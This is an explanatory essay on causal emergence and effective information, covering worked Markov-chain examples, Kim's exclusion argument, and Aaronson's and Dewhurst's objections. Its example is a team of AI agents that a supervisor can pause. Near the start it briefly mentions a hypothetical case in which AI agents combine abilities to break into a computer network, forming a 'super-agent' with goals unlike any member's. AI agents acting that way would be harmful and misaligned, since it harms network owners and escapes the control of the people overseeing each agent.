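# Effective information and causal emergence as ways to find the scale of an agent's causal power

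## The question of scale and the terms needed to state it

Causal emergence is a theory about the scale at which a system's causes are strongest. You can describe almost anything at more than one scale: a gas as molecules or as a temperature, a company as employees or as a firm. According to the theory, a coarse description sometimes captures stronger causal relationships than a detailed one. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposed this in 2013 with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi. Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* recounts how they came to the idea from the study of consciousness. They measured causal strength in bits using effective information, which came from Tononi's earlier work.

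The same question arises about groups of AI agents. For example, a team of agents might break into a computer network. One agent looks for weak points, another writes code to exploit them, and a third runs the code and reports back. None of them could have done it alone. Did the individual members cause the break-in, or did the team? Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, mention a cyberattack of this kind, in which agents combine abilities that are harmless separately. They worry more broadly that simple systems might accidentally form a "super-agent" with capabilities and goals that differ from those of any member. An engineer who blames a member will retrain or replace it, but if the break-in resulted from how the team was arranged, a new agent in the same role may well do the same thing.

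### States, interventions and groups of states

A break-in has too many moving parts to calculate with, so consider a much smaller team. Two agents share a job and take turns. After each step a random draw decides which of them works next. A supervisor can pause the job, and a paused job stays paused until the supervisor restarts it. The team has three states, and a transition matrix lists the probability of moving from each state to each next state:

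| Now | Next: first agent works | Next: second agent works | Next: paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent works | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Second agent works | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Paused | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A system like this is a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for its next state depend only on its present state. The three states are the microscale, the most detailed description under consideration. Much more detailed descriptions could include the agents' prompts, their network weights and the electronics that run them.

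Someone who only watches this team never finds out what a pause does, because while the job runs, the turn passes at random between the agents. To find out, somebody has to press the button. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator to mark this difference between watching and intervening. The expression do(paused) means that the analyst puts the team into the paused state, whatever state it would otherwise have been in, and then looks at the next step. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) summarises Pearl's ranking of causal knowledge, which places intervention above association (what goes with what) and below counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise).

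Association can be enough for prediction. In his explainer *a primer on causal emergence*, Hoel points out that swimwear sales in June could predict air conditioner sales in July, though nobody thinks one causes the other. A randomised trial breaks such links because only the experimenter's coin toss determines who gets the treatment. Setting a system's states at random also breaks them. The analyst must still choose how often to set each state, and this choice is called the intervention distribution. In a simple two-arm trial, each arm has probability one half.

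Coarse-graining is the rule that merges several microscale states into one. For the small team, an obvious rule merges "first agent works" and "second agent works" into a single state, "working", and leaves "paused" alone, which gives a macroscale with two states. Hoel's example in Quanta Magazine merges many more states. It has two groups of ten neurons, and a firing neuron in one group usually makes some neuron in the other fire, though which one is unpredictable. Counting how many neurons fire reduces a group's 1,024 possible patterns to eleven totals, with 210 different patterns merged into the total "six".

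Nobody can put the team into "working" without giving the turn to one agent or the other. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, therefore defines an intervention on a macroscale state as an average over interventions on the states inside it. So do(working) means giving the turn to the first agent in half the trials and to the second in the other half. Averaging the first two rows of the matrix, and adding up the columns that now belong together, gives the macroscale's own transition matrix:

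| Now | Next: working | Next: paused |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 0 |
| Paused | 0 | 1 |

All the randomness has gone. It concerned only which agent had the turn, and the coarse description leaves that out.

Moving from the microscale to the macroscale also changes the intervention distribution, even when an analyst sets the states at each scale equally often. Setting the three microscale states equally often pauses the team in a third of the trials, whereas setting the two macroscale states equally often pauses it in half of them and gives each agent the turn in a quarter.

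### Measuring in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. If each outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy in bits is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). Each side of a fair coin contributes ½ × 1, so the coin's entropy is 1 bit, the uncertainty removed by answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0.

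Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. It is written I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Hoel's primer applies it to a faulty light whose bulb is on 80% of the time when the switch is up and always off when the switch is down. If a fair coin sets the switch, the bulb is on in 40% of trials, so its entropy is 0.97 bits. The remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits when the switch is known to be up and zero when it is known to be down, which averages to 0.36 bits. The mutual information between switch and bulb is therefore 0.97 − 0.36 = 0.61 bits. It would be 1 bit if the bulb were repaired.

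The calculation for the team of agents runs the same way, with the team's state as X and its next state as Y. It needs a transition matrix and a distribution over starting states, and the result depends on both:

| Starting states | Uncertainty about the next state | Uncertainty left when one knows the starting state | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job running, nobody intervenes: first agent 1/2, second agent 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
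| First agent 1/3, second agent 1/3, paused 1/3 | 1.585 | 0.667 | 0.918 |
| First agent 1/4, second agent 1/4, paused 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Working 1/2, paused 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Working 2/3, paused 1/3 | 0.918 | 0 | 0.918 |

The zero in the top row is the value a passive observer would get. In *Emergence as the conversion of information*, Varley and Hoel (2022) deliberately use that kind of distribution, the one a system settles into when left to run, because they want to measure the total information in its ordinary dynamics. Effective information, by contrast, is the mutual information when the analyst sets every state equally often. For the team, it is 0.918 bits at the microscale and 1 bit at the macroscale.

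The gain is small, and it is puzzling because the macroscale contains nothing that the microscale lacks and only ignores a distinction that the microscale makes. The third row of figures makes it more puzzling, because the microscale also reaches 1 bit when the analyst sets its states in the proportions that the macroscale experiment implies.

### Supervenience and the exclusion argument

The detailed description fixes every coarser one, and philosophers call this relation supervenience. A set of properties A supervenes on a set B when no two things can differ in A without differing in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a perfect forger, whose copy of an El Greco matches the original down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy may differ in price and in who painted it, but it cannot differ in the arrangement of colours on the canvas,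 because that arrangement supervenes on the microscopic details. In the same way, the team cannot go from "working" to "paused" without a change in its microscale state. The microscale state can still change while the team stays "working", for example when the turn passes from one agent to the other.

Hoel accepts supervenience, so causal emergence involves no extra force or substance at the higher level. But supervenience also exposes higher-level causes to the best-known argument against them, the exclusion argument, which philosophers associate above all with Jaegwon Kim. Kim applied it to mental states. Suppose that a mental state such as pain always occurs through some physical brain state but is not identical to it. The brain state is already enough to produce the behaviour, so the pain seems to have no causal role left. In a passage from 1991, excerpted in *Kim on Causal Exclusion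 2*, Kim held that there can be at most "one fully sufficient cause, for any single event". Otherwise the behaviour would have two independent causes, each sufficient by itself, as when two bullets kill a man at the same instant. Kim thought it absurd that this would happen whenever anybody acts on a pain.

*Exclusion Excluded* (Weslake, 2024) sets out the problem as four claims that cannot all be true: (1) mental properties are distinct from physical properties but necessitated by them; (2) every event has a complete causal explanation in physical terms; (3) some events have causal explanations in mental terms; and (4) a complete causal explanation in terms of one set of properties rules out any causal explanation in terms of a different set. Anyone who thinks the mind is a cause and cannot be reduced to physics has to give up (2) or (4).

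This reasoning applies to more than minds. Whenever the team is "working", it is because one agent has the turn. If that is the first agent, the first row of the transition matrix gives the probability of each possible next state, and the fact that the team is also "working" changes none of these probabilities. By Kim's reasoning, the team-level state therefore has no effects of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* notes that the threat extends to any property that different physical arrangements can realise, which would include most of biology and geology. Some philosophers, including Jerry Fodor, find this reassuring because hardly anyone doubts that geological properties have effects. Others reply that everyday confidence in geology does not explain how its properties could have effects of their own.

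Philosophers have given three broad kinds of reply. The first is that the two levels explain different things. A physical state of the brain explains the exact path of a raised arm, while a belief explains why the movement was the hailing of a cab. The second is that the higher property inherits its powers from the physical one, so the two do not compete, just as a man does not compete with his own foot when he steps on someone's toe. The third is that the two are the same property.

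None of these replies includes a way to measure anything. In 2016 Hoel treated the question as a choice between causal models, which can be scored. The small team illustrates his starting intuition. The rows for the two agents are identical, so swapping one for the other changes nothing about what comes next, whereas switching from "working" to "paused" changes everything. It therefore seems perverse to say that the team is still running a step later because it was the first agent's turn. *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026) makes the same point about a thermostat that reads 20°C. The reading requires the air to be at that temperature. Someone could also predict the reading from the exact arrangement of the air molecules, but that arrangement isn't necessary, because countless others would have produced the same reading.

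A reductionist can accept all of this and still object that a macroscale is only a convenient summary, which never contains more information than its original. Hoel argued in 2016 that the macroscale can still have more effective information, because effective information measures how reliably and distinctly interventions produce their effects, and a good grouping can raise it by more than the loss of states lowers it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, regards this gain as an artefact. He thinks the macroscale distribution should come from adding up the microscale one, in which case the team would be "working" in two thirds of the trials and would score 0.918 bits at both scales. Hoel has since revised his position, and in the 2026 paper he divides causal contributions among many scales, so that a macroscale adds to the microscale's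 contribution instead of replacing it. Fernando Rosas and colleagues, whose theory Yuan and colleagues present alongside Hoel's, examine a system's observed dynamics for information about the future that its parts carry jointly and none carries alone. Jørgensen and colleagues use goals, and count a group as one agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does.

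## The case that a larger scale can have more causal power

The small team gained only 0.08 bits when its two working states became one. According to the first theory, gains can be much larger, and randomness is not their only source.

### From parts of a network to whole systems

Tononi and Olaf Sporns introduced effective information (EI) in *Measuring information integration* (2003), as part of their research on consciousness. To measure how strongly one part of a network affects another, they split a set of elements into two parts, A and B, fed maximum-entropy noise into the connections leading out of A, and measured the resulting entropy in B. Tononi explained in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004) that B cannot influence A once noise has replaced A's own activity, so any information the two share must come from A's effects on B. The noise also covers every output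 A could produce, including those that would never occur if the network ran by itself.

Tononi's theory concerns integrated information, roughly the EI across a network's weakest internal link. He already expected this quantity to peak at some grain size in space and time. For the brain, he suggested minicolumns, which are small groups of densely connected neurons, and intervals of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. A whole minicolumn firing together may have a large effect on the rest of the brain, while scattered firing by individual neurons may have hardly any.

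Balduzzi and Tononi later calculated EI for a system treated as a single entity. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* gives an example with two pairs of elements and no connection between the pairs. The whole system has an EI of 4 bits, but each pair generates 2 of those bits on its own. A high EI is therefore not evidence that a system's parts are integrated, so Tononi needed a separate measure of integration.

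*Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013), by Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi, made the comparison between scales. Hoel reprinted the paper and its supplement in his doctoral thesis, *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (2016). He then restated the theory in terms of interventions and communication channels in *When the map is better than the territory* (2017).

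### What effective information rewards

Take a system with n states and set each of them equally often. Let p(j|i) be the probability that state i leads to state j, and let q(j) be the average of p(j|i) over all the starting states. Together the q(j) make up the average effect, which is what someone should expect at the next step without knowing which state the analyst chose. Hoel defines EI as the average divergence of each state's effects from this average effect:

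EI = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ [p(j|i) / q(j)]

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Hoel calls it the effect information of state i. It is zero if setting the system to that state gives the same probabilities for what happens next as setting it at random, and large if that state leads to outcomes that other states rarely produce. Its average over all states equals the mutual information between interventions and effects, so this formula gives the small team the same scores as before.

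The formula also separates two ways in which a cause can be weak. Multiplying both p(j|i) and q(j) by n leaves their ratio unchanged, so the logarithm splits into two terms:

log₂ [p(j|i) / q(j)] = log₂ [n p(j|i)] − log₂ [n q(j)]

Averaged over the whole system, the first term comes to log₂ n minus the average entropy of a state's effects. The second comes to log₂ n minus the entropy of the average effect. Dividing each by log₂ n gives two numbers between 0 and 1:

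determinism = 1 − (average entropy of a state's effects) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − (entropy of the average effect) / log₂ n

Effectiveness is determinism minus degeneracy, and so EI = effectiveness × log₂ n.

Determinism is high when each state reliably produces one effect. Hoel connects it with sufficiency, since a reliable cause is enough to bring about its effect. Degeneracy is high when many states lead to the same effect. He connects it with necessity, because if four states lead to the same effect, none of them was needed for it.

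He illustrates this with three chains of four states. In the first, every state leads with certainty to a different state, and the system runs in a cycle. In the second, states 1 and 2 each lead to state 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, while states 3 and 4 both lead to state 4. In the third, every state leads to all four with equal probability.

| Chain | Determinism | Degeneracy | Effectiveness | EI in bits |
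|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mixed | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the cycle, the average effect is 1/4 for each state, and each row gives one state a probability of 1, so every state has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of effect information. In the mixed chain, the average effect is 1/6 for each of the first three states and 1/2 for the fourth. State 1 doubles the probability of each of its three possible effects from 1/6 to 1/3, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. State 3 doubles the probability of state 4 from 1/2 to 1, which also gives 1 bit. All four states therefore score 1 bit. In the random chain, every row equals the average, so every state scores zero. A chain in which every state led to state 1 would also score zero, because perfect degeneracy would cancel its perfect determinism.

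At a given effectiveness, the factor log₂ n makes EI higher when there are more alternatives. An ordinary light switch and a dimmer with 256 settings can both have an effectiveness of 1, but the switch has an EI of 1 bit and the dimmer has 8, since someone turning the dial can bring about any of 256 levels of brightness. Merging states always lowers log₂ n, so a macroscale can have a higher EI than a more detailed description only if its effectiveness rises by a larger factor than log₂ n falls.

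### An eight-state chain in full

Hoel's main example has seven states that scatter evenly among themselves and an eighth that repeats forever:

| Now | Next: each of states 1 to 7 | Next: state 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of states 1 to 7 | 1/7 | 0 |
| State 8 | 0 | 1 |

This is also the matrix for a team of seven agents who draw lots for every turn, with state 8 as the pause.

State 1 receives a probability of 1/7 from each of seven starting states and nothing from the eighth, so its average probability over all eight is 1/8. The same is true of states 2 to 7. State 8 receives a probability of 1 from itself and nothing from the others, which also averages to 1/8. The average effect is therefore even, so degeneracy is zero.

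The next step is to compare each row with that average. Setting the system to any of the first seven states raises the probability of seven outcomes from 1/8 to 1/7, so its effect information is log₂ (8/7) = 0.193 bits. An observer learns little more than that the next state won't be state 8. Setting the system to state 8 raises the probability of one outcome from 1/8 to 1, so its effect information is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The average is (7 × 0.193 + 3) / 8 = 0.54 bits, which Hoel prints as 0.55. Dividing this by the maximum of log₂ 8 = 3 bits gives an effectiveness of only 0.18.

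Merging the first seven states into one gives a macroscale with two states. To intervene on the merged state, the analyst sets each of the seven original states in a seventh of the trials. Whichever one the analyst sets, the next state is also among the seven, so the merged state always leads back to itself. The other state does too. The macroscale therefore has an effectiveness of 1, and multiplying this by log₂ 2, which is also 1, gives an EI of 1 bit, 0.46 bits more than at the microscale.

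The 2013 paper splits such a gain into two parts. The first is the rise in effectiveness multiplied by the macroscale's log₂ n, here (1 − 0.18) × 1 = 0.82 bits. The second is the microscale's effectiveness multiplied by the change in log₂ n, here 0.18 × (1 − 3) = −0.36 bits, and it is a loss whenever the macroscale has fewer states. In this chain, log₂ n falls to a third, but effectiveness rises more than fivefold.

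Seven is not a special number. Hoel generalises the example to n states, of which n − 1 scatter among themselves and one repeats. The calculation above then gives the microscale (1/n) log₂ n + ((n − 1)/n) log₂ [n/(n − 1)] bits, while the macroscale always has 1 bit:

| Number of states | EI at the microscale | EI at the macroscale |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the small team) | 0.92 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1 |
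| 8 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 |

With 999 agents drawing lots, a description that names whoever has the turn captures almost no causal information by this measure, even though the pause button works as well as it did with two agents. Part of the drop comes from the intervention distribution, because only one trial in a thousand is a pause. Critics mainly object that the measure depends on this distribution.

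The merged states need not behave identically. Hoel gives another version in which each of the first seven states has its own pattern of transition probabilities. For example, one never leads to states 6 or 7, and another leads back to itself with probability 3/7. These differences raise the microscale's effective information to 0.81 bits. The macroscale still has more, at 1 bit, because no state in the group leads to state 8.

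### Gains without any randomness

A macroscale can have higher EI than its microscale even when there is no noise to average out. In Hoel's next chain, states 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 1 with certainty, and state 4 leads to itself. Determinism is 1, but three quarters of all interventions end in state 1 and a quarter in state 4, so the average effect has an entropy of 0.81 bits out of a possible 2. Degeneracy is therefore 0.59, and EI is (1 − 0.59) × 2 = 0.81 bits. The noisy four-state chain in the table above has the same EI, although three of its states each scatter over three outcomes instead of converging on one. Merging the first three states raises EI to 1 bit in both chains.

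The 2013 paper gives a larger example of the same thing in a network of six AND gates. An AND gate switches on only if both its inputs were on a moment before. The gates form three pairs in a ring, and both gates in a pair take their inputs from the two gates of the pair behind them. A pair therefore switches on if both gates behind it were on, and switches off in the other three cases. Each link in the ring works like the four-state chain just described, with three states leading to the same state and the fourth leading to a different one. Each link contributes 0.81 bits, for a total of 2.43 bits out of a possible 6.

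Hoel and his co-authors then treat each pair as one element, which is "on" when both gates are on and "off" otherwise. Every macroscale element now copies the one behind it. The three elements have eight possible states, and each leads to a different next state, so EI is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The rise in effectiveness adds about 1.8 bits, and the smaller number of states subtracts about 1.2.

Their grouping rules prevent an easy way to cheat by requiring that a macroscale retain no information about which microscale element did what. For a pair of gates, a macroscale can divide the states into "both on" and "anything else", but it can't separate "only the first is on" from "only the second is on", because telling these apart requires knowing which gate is which.

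Noise and convergence can also occur together. In a network of four unreliable AND gates, grouping the gates into two pairs raises EI from 1.15 to 1.55 bits. Determinism increases from 0.34 to 0.78, which accounts for 91% of the gain in effectiveness, and lower degeneracy accounts for the rest.

The method doesn't always favour the larger scale. The supplement describes a circuit that computes "exclusive or", meaning that its output is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. The circuit has nine reliable gates, and few of their states converge. It has 7.43 bits of EI when described gate by gate, but only 2 bits when described as one large gate with its inputs and output. By this measure, the smaller scale has more causal power, though an engineer might well prefer the second description for its simplicity.

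### Grouping moments in time

A description can also be too fine in time. The 2013 paper has an example with two neuron-like elements that communicate in bursts. When one receives two spikes in a row, it sends out two spikes in a row. A single time step is too short to contain a burst, and EI measured over one step is only 0.16 bits. Measured over two steps at once, Hoel and his co-authors report, it is 1.38 bits. They then merge each pair of steps into one longer step, in which an element is "on" if it fired twice and "off" otherwise. Each element now copies the other perfectly, and EI is 2 bits.

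Their most elaborate system is grouped over both space and time. It has nine elements in three clusters that imitate minicolumns, and each cluster responds to synchronised bursts from the others. Treating each cluster as a single element that is inhibited, receptive or bursting over two time steps raises EI from 0.59 to 3.51 bits, the largest gain in the paper. The example shows what Tononi had in mind in 2004. But because the system has more than 260,000 microscale states, they did not search all the alternative groupings. They assumed that the grouping that had worked in smaller examples was also the best one here.

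Exhaustive search quickly becomes impossible as a system grows. By one count, a system of two on-off elements requires 5 calculations of EI, three elements require 27 and four require 180. Yuan and colleagues describe a neural network called NIS+ that instead learns a grouping from data by maximising EI directly. This makes larger systems manageable, though the learned grouping may not be the best one.

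### The micro level loses its place

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi used these results to reverse the conclusion of Kim's exclusion argument. They accept supervenience and agree with Kim that causation in a system occurs at only one level at a time. Kim assumed that this must be the lowest level, but they hold that it is whichever scale has the highest EI, which in the AND-gate network is the scale of pairs. The macroscale then "wins causally against the micro and takes its place", which they call supersedence. In Weslake's terms, they still hold that one complete causal explanation rules out others, but they reject the claim that the physical details always supply one.

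This reply works only if EI measures what Kim meant by a cause. Kim was writing about single events, but EI is an average over every state in a system, and a scale with a higher average can be worse for particular states. In the eight-state chain, merging the first seven states raises the effect information of each from 0.19 bits to 1, but lowers that of state 8 from 3 bits to 1. If someone presses pause and the team stays paused, the detailed description has the stronger cause for that event by the theory's own measure. Hoel dropped the idea of a single best scale in his 2026 paper.

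In *Consilience in Causation*, Renzo Comolatti and Hoel tested whether the gains were peculiar to EI. They compared more than a dozen measures of causation from several fields, and every one showed causal emergence in some systems. EI was the most conservative of those they analysed. They say the measures agree because all of them respond in some way to determinism and degeneracy. The finding therefore doesn't depend on one formula, but it gives less support to the idea that macroscales are real causes, because a sceptic who thinks determinism and degeneracy are the wrong basis for measuring causation can object to all the measures.

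### A macroscale as an error-correcting code

In a 2017 paper, Hoel proposed an explanation for how a description can gain causal power by losing detail. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s, studied channels such as telephone lines, which turn inputs into outputs with fixed probabilities. On a bad line, the letters B, D and P may be impossible to tell apart. If two people agree to treat them as one letter, their alphabet is smaller, but every letter they send is received correctly.

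A transition matrix has the same form as a channel, with interventions as its inputs and the next states as its outputs. On this view, a macroscale is a code that a system's own causal structure makes reliable. Hoel imagines sending a message of twelve binary digits through the four-state chain in which each of the first three states leads at random to one of those three, and the fourth always repeats. If each state stands for its own pair of digits, the message takes six interventions. Each carries 2 bits, but 1.19 are lost to noise and 0.81 get through, so the message will probably arrive full of errors. If any of the first three states stands for 0 and the fourth stands for 1, the message takes twelve interventions, but each delivers a full bit and the message arrives without errors.

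Shannon showed that how much information gets through a channel depends on how often one uses each input. The channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any choice of input frequencies can achieve:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

Hoel defines the causal capacity of a system in the same way, as the highest EI over the available intervention distributions. Shannon's sender can choose any frequencies, but the distributions available to Hoel's analyst are only those that correspond to some model of the system. If the model merges three states, for example, each of them must receive a third of the group's share of the interventions.

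The causal capacity can therefore never exceed the channel capacity, C. Choosing a macroscale determines how often the analyst sets each microscale state, and merging outcomes afterwards cannot add information about which intervention the analyst made. So a macroscale's EI is at most the value for the microscale at those same frequencies, which is at most C.

Merging is only one of the modelling choices Hoel allows. An analyst may also leave states out, hold an element at a fixed value, or let it vary in the background without including it in the model. Another of his eight-state chains shows what difference this makes. Six of its states lead anywhere at random, and each of the last two repeats forever. The microscale has 0.63 bits. Hoel leaves out the six random states and keeps the two reliable ones, which gives 1 bit. Merging the six into one state does better still:

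| Description | Bits |
|---|---|
| All eight states, set equally often | 0.63 |
| Only the two reliable states | 1 |
| The six random states merged, the other two separate | 1.21 |
| Channel capacity | 1.25 |

Reaching 1.25 bits requires using a random state in 4 out of 19 trials and dividing the rest equally between the two reliable states. The merged model treats all three of its states alike, so it uses a random state in a third of its trials and falls slightly short. In a larger system of eight elements, Hoel searched numerically for the channel capacity and found that EI came closer to it as he allowed more kinds of modelling choice.

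The comparison with channels also shows where causal emergence cannot occur. Hoel calls a channel symmetric if all its rows contain the same probabilities in a different order, and so do all its columns. If the rows meet this condition but the columns only have equal sums, the channel is weakly symmetric. Information theorists have proved that both kinds of channel reach their capacity when every input is used equally often. The microscale already uses its inputs this way, so no macroscale can improve on it. The four-state cycle and the random chain are both symmetric, with capacities of 2 bits and zero respectively. The first eight-state chain has equal column sums, but it isn't weakly symmetric because seven of its rows spread their probability over several states and one concentrates it on a single state.

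Asymmetry alone is not enough for a gain, however. The mixed four-state chain is asymmetric but shows none. Its states form two equally large classes that an observer can tell apart by their effects, so setting all four states equally often uses each class half the time, which already achieves the chain's capacity of 1 bit. A gain requires an imbalance, with too many of the microscale's interventions going to states that have the same effect or no specific effect.

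### If the lowest level is perfectly reliable

Suppose that every microscale state leads to exactly one next state and that no two lead to the same one. Determinism is then 1, degeneracy is 0, and EI is log₂ n, the maximum for n states. Any macroscale has fewer states, so its EI must be lower, and causal emergence is impossible.

Fundamental physics may well be like this. In classical mechanics, the exact state of an isolated system fixes a single future and a single past. If the fundamental laws do the same, then for the universe as a whole the microscale always has the most causal power, as reductionists claim.

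Hoel replies that the condition is strict and that nobody knows whether it holds, because both physics and the attempt to derive causal relationships from it are unfinished. He adds that even if it did hold, it would hold only for systems completely cut off from their surroundings, and every real system receives noise from outside. Finally, he argues that the theory would be useful in any case. Scientists often don't know the true microscale or can't model it, and even the finest level at which they can intervene may be noisy. They still have to choose a scale to work at, and they can use EI to find the one with the most reliable and distinctive causes.

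The last point is convincing, but it defends a more modest theory. If noise comes from outside a system, a description that includes the source may remove the noise and change which scale has the highest EI. Suppose turns in the small team follow a fixed list of four instead of being random. The system cycles through the list, keeping its place during a pause. With three team states and four list positions, the microscale now has twelve states, is completely deterministic and has an EI of 2.92 bits. The grouping into "working" and "paused", which had the higher EI before, still has only 1 bit.

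The best description of this team tracks the position in the list and ignores only who has the turn. It has eight states, each leading to a different next state, so it scores 3 bits. There is still causal emergence because the microscale remains degenerate, since who works next depends only on the list, not on who is working now. A finer description that also recorded who had taken every past turn would remove the degeneracy too, and then no grouping could score higher.

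## The objection that the gain comes from the choice of interventions

In the first theory, the analyst pauses the team in an eighth of the trials to score the microscale of the eight-state chain, but in half of them to score the macroscale. Critics say that this difference, not the coarser description, produces the whole gain. Their claim is easy to check by calculating the score at each scale for any proportion of pauses.

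### One curve for both scales

Let p be the probability that the analyst sets the chain to state 8, the pause, and let the seven working states share the rest equally, so that each gets (1 − p)/7. The next state is then a pause with probability p and any particular working state with probability (1 − p)/7. The uncertainty about it has two parts:

H(next state) = h(p) + (1 − p) log₂ 7

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

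Here h(p) is the uncertainty about whether the team will be paused, and (1 − p) log₂ 7 is the uncertainty about which agent will have the turn if it isn't. Knowing the starting state removes all the uncertainty about the pause but none about the turn, which is assigned at random. So (1 − p) log₂ 7 remains, and the mutual information is h(p).

The macroscale description leaves out whose turn it is. Knowing the starting state reduces the uncertainty about the next state from h(p) to zero, so the mutual information is again h(p).

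| Probability of setting the pause | How it might arise | Bits at either scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody ever pauses the team | 0 |
| 0.01 | A supervisor who rarely intervenes | 0.08 |
| 1/8 | All eight microscale states equally often | 0.54 |
| 1/2 | Both macroscale states equally often | 1 |
| 0.99 | A team that hardly ever runs | 0.08 |

Hoel takes the microscale's value from this curve at 1/8 and the macroscale's value at 1/2. The difference is the gain of 0.46 bits, and it would be the same if both values came from the microscale.

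The scales do come apart when the merged states behave differently from one another, but then the microscale is ahead. In Hoel's other version of this chain, knowing who works now gives a slight clue to who works next. The clue is worth 0.30 bits in every trial that starts with the team running:

| Probability of setting the pause | Bits at the microscale | Bits at the macroscale |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
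| 1/2 | 1.15 | 1 |

The microscale has more information in both rows. The theory's gain of 0.19 bits comes from comparing the microscale figure in the top row with the macroscale figure in the bottom row.

### The data processing inequality

A theorem of information theory extends this result to every system. According to the data processing inequality, nothing you do to a signal after receiving it can increase the information it carries about its source. Merging states is one of the things you might do. Let X be the microscale state that the analyst sets, Y the next microscale state, and F the group that X belongs to. Since X determines F, the information splits in two:

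I(X;Y) = I(F;Y) + I(X;Y|F)

The last term is what you learn about the next state from knowing which member of the group the analyst set. It is zero for agents who draw lots. It is never negative, so I(F;Y) can't exceed I(X;Y). The same argument applies to the effects. If G is the group that Y belongs to, I(F;G) can't exceed I(F;Y). A macroscale that shares its distribution with the microscale therefore can't have more information than the microscale.

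*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes sharing a distribution as pushing it forward from the microscale to the macroscale. Pushing the uniform distribution over eight states forward gives 7/8 and 1/8, whereas the macroscale's EI uses 1/2 and 1/2.

Any rise in EI at the macroscale therefore comes from changing the proportions of the interventions. An analyst can separate this effect from that of merging by first changing the microscale proportions to those of the macroscale experiment and then merging the states. In the second version of the chain, changing the proportions adds 0.34 bits and merging removes 0.15. In other systems, changing the proportions may add more or less, but merging never adds anything.

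If every group contains the same number of microscale states, setting all the states equally often also sets all the groups equally often. The two experiments then use the same proportions, so grouping the states this way can never raise EI over a given time step.

The result also depends on how finely the analyst describes the states they don't merge. Suppose the team's log attaches one of seven reason codes to every pause, and the code changes at random at each step while the pause lasts. Half of the fourteen microscale states are now pauses. Setting all fourteen equally often gives p = 1/2, so the microscale has 1 bit of EI and causal emergence disappears. With 693 codes, p rises to 0.99, the microscale's EI falls to 0.08 bits, and the macroscale has a large advantage again, even though the pause button and the agents haven't changed.

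### Aaronson's and Dewhurst's versions of the objection

Aaronson made this argument in a 2017 blog post, calling the gain a "normalization issue". He wrote that if the two distributions had to agree, knowing the exact state would always be at least as useful for prediction as knowing an approximation, since anyone who knows the exact state can work out the approximation. His example differs slightly from Hoel's because his first seven states all lead to state 1 instead of scattering. The mutual information is still h(p), so he gets the same 0.54 bits and 1 bit.

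Aaronson's post accepts higher-level causes, and he is happy to say that he scratched his nose because it itched. He objects to the suggestion that such explanations pose any problem for reductionism, and he finds it absurd that an event should have one true cause at one scale. A dropped rock falls because someone let go of it, because it is heavier than air and because spacetime is curved, and the best answer depends on whether a small child or Einstein is asking. On this view, a higher score for the macroscale would not rule out causes at the microscale, even if the comparison were fair.

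Hoel replied in the comments that nearly everyone accepts some exclusion, since nobody treats an arbitrary grouping of states as a cause alongside the sensible ones. He also distinguished the strong claim that a system has a definite causal structure with a best scale from the weak claim that scientists who analyse causes have to choose a scale, and that their choice affects how strong the causes turn out to be. The calculations above are compatible with the weak claim, provided that "how strong" includes the effect of changing the experiment.

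The philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, examines the meaning of "cause" rather than the arithmetic. Hoel's measure is built on interventionism, the view that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. James Woodward, who developed the best-known version, meant it mainly as an account of how scientists find and use causes. Dewhurst says such a measure can show that a macroscale gives better causal explanations, but he doubts it can show that new causal powers exist there.

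Suppose that EI did measure powers. Dewhurst points out that nobody can intervene on a macroscale state without also intervening on a microscale state, so if power increased at the macroscale, something should also have changed at the microscale. Yet "nothing has changed other than our way of describing the system". In the title of the version published in 2021, Dewhurst asks whether the result is "neither causal nor emergent".

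Dewhurst suggests that Hoel has found a way to detect what Daniel Dennett called real patterns. In the definition Dewhurst takes from James Ladyman and Don Ross, a pattern is real if it supports predictions from some physically possible point of view and encodes something about the world more efficiently than a complete list of details would. It must also capture an aspect of the world that would otherwise go untracked from that point of view. For example, anyone who tracks whether the team is "working" or "paused" can perfectly predict its next macroscale state using only one bit of memory. Whether a pattern is efficient in this way is objective, so Dewhurst isn't calling the macroscale an illusion. He allows that if causation consists only of such informational relationships, the macroscale might count as emergent in a weak sense.

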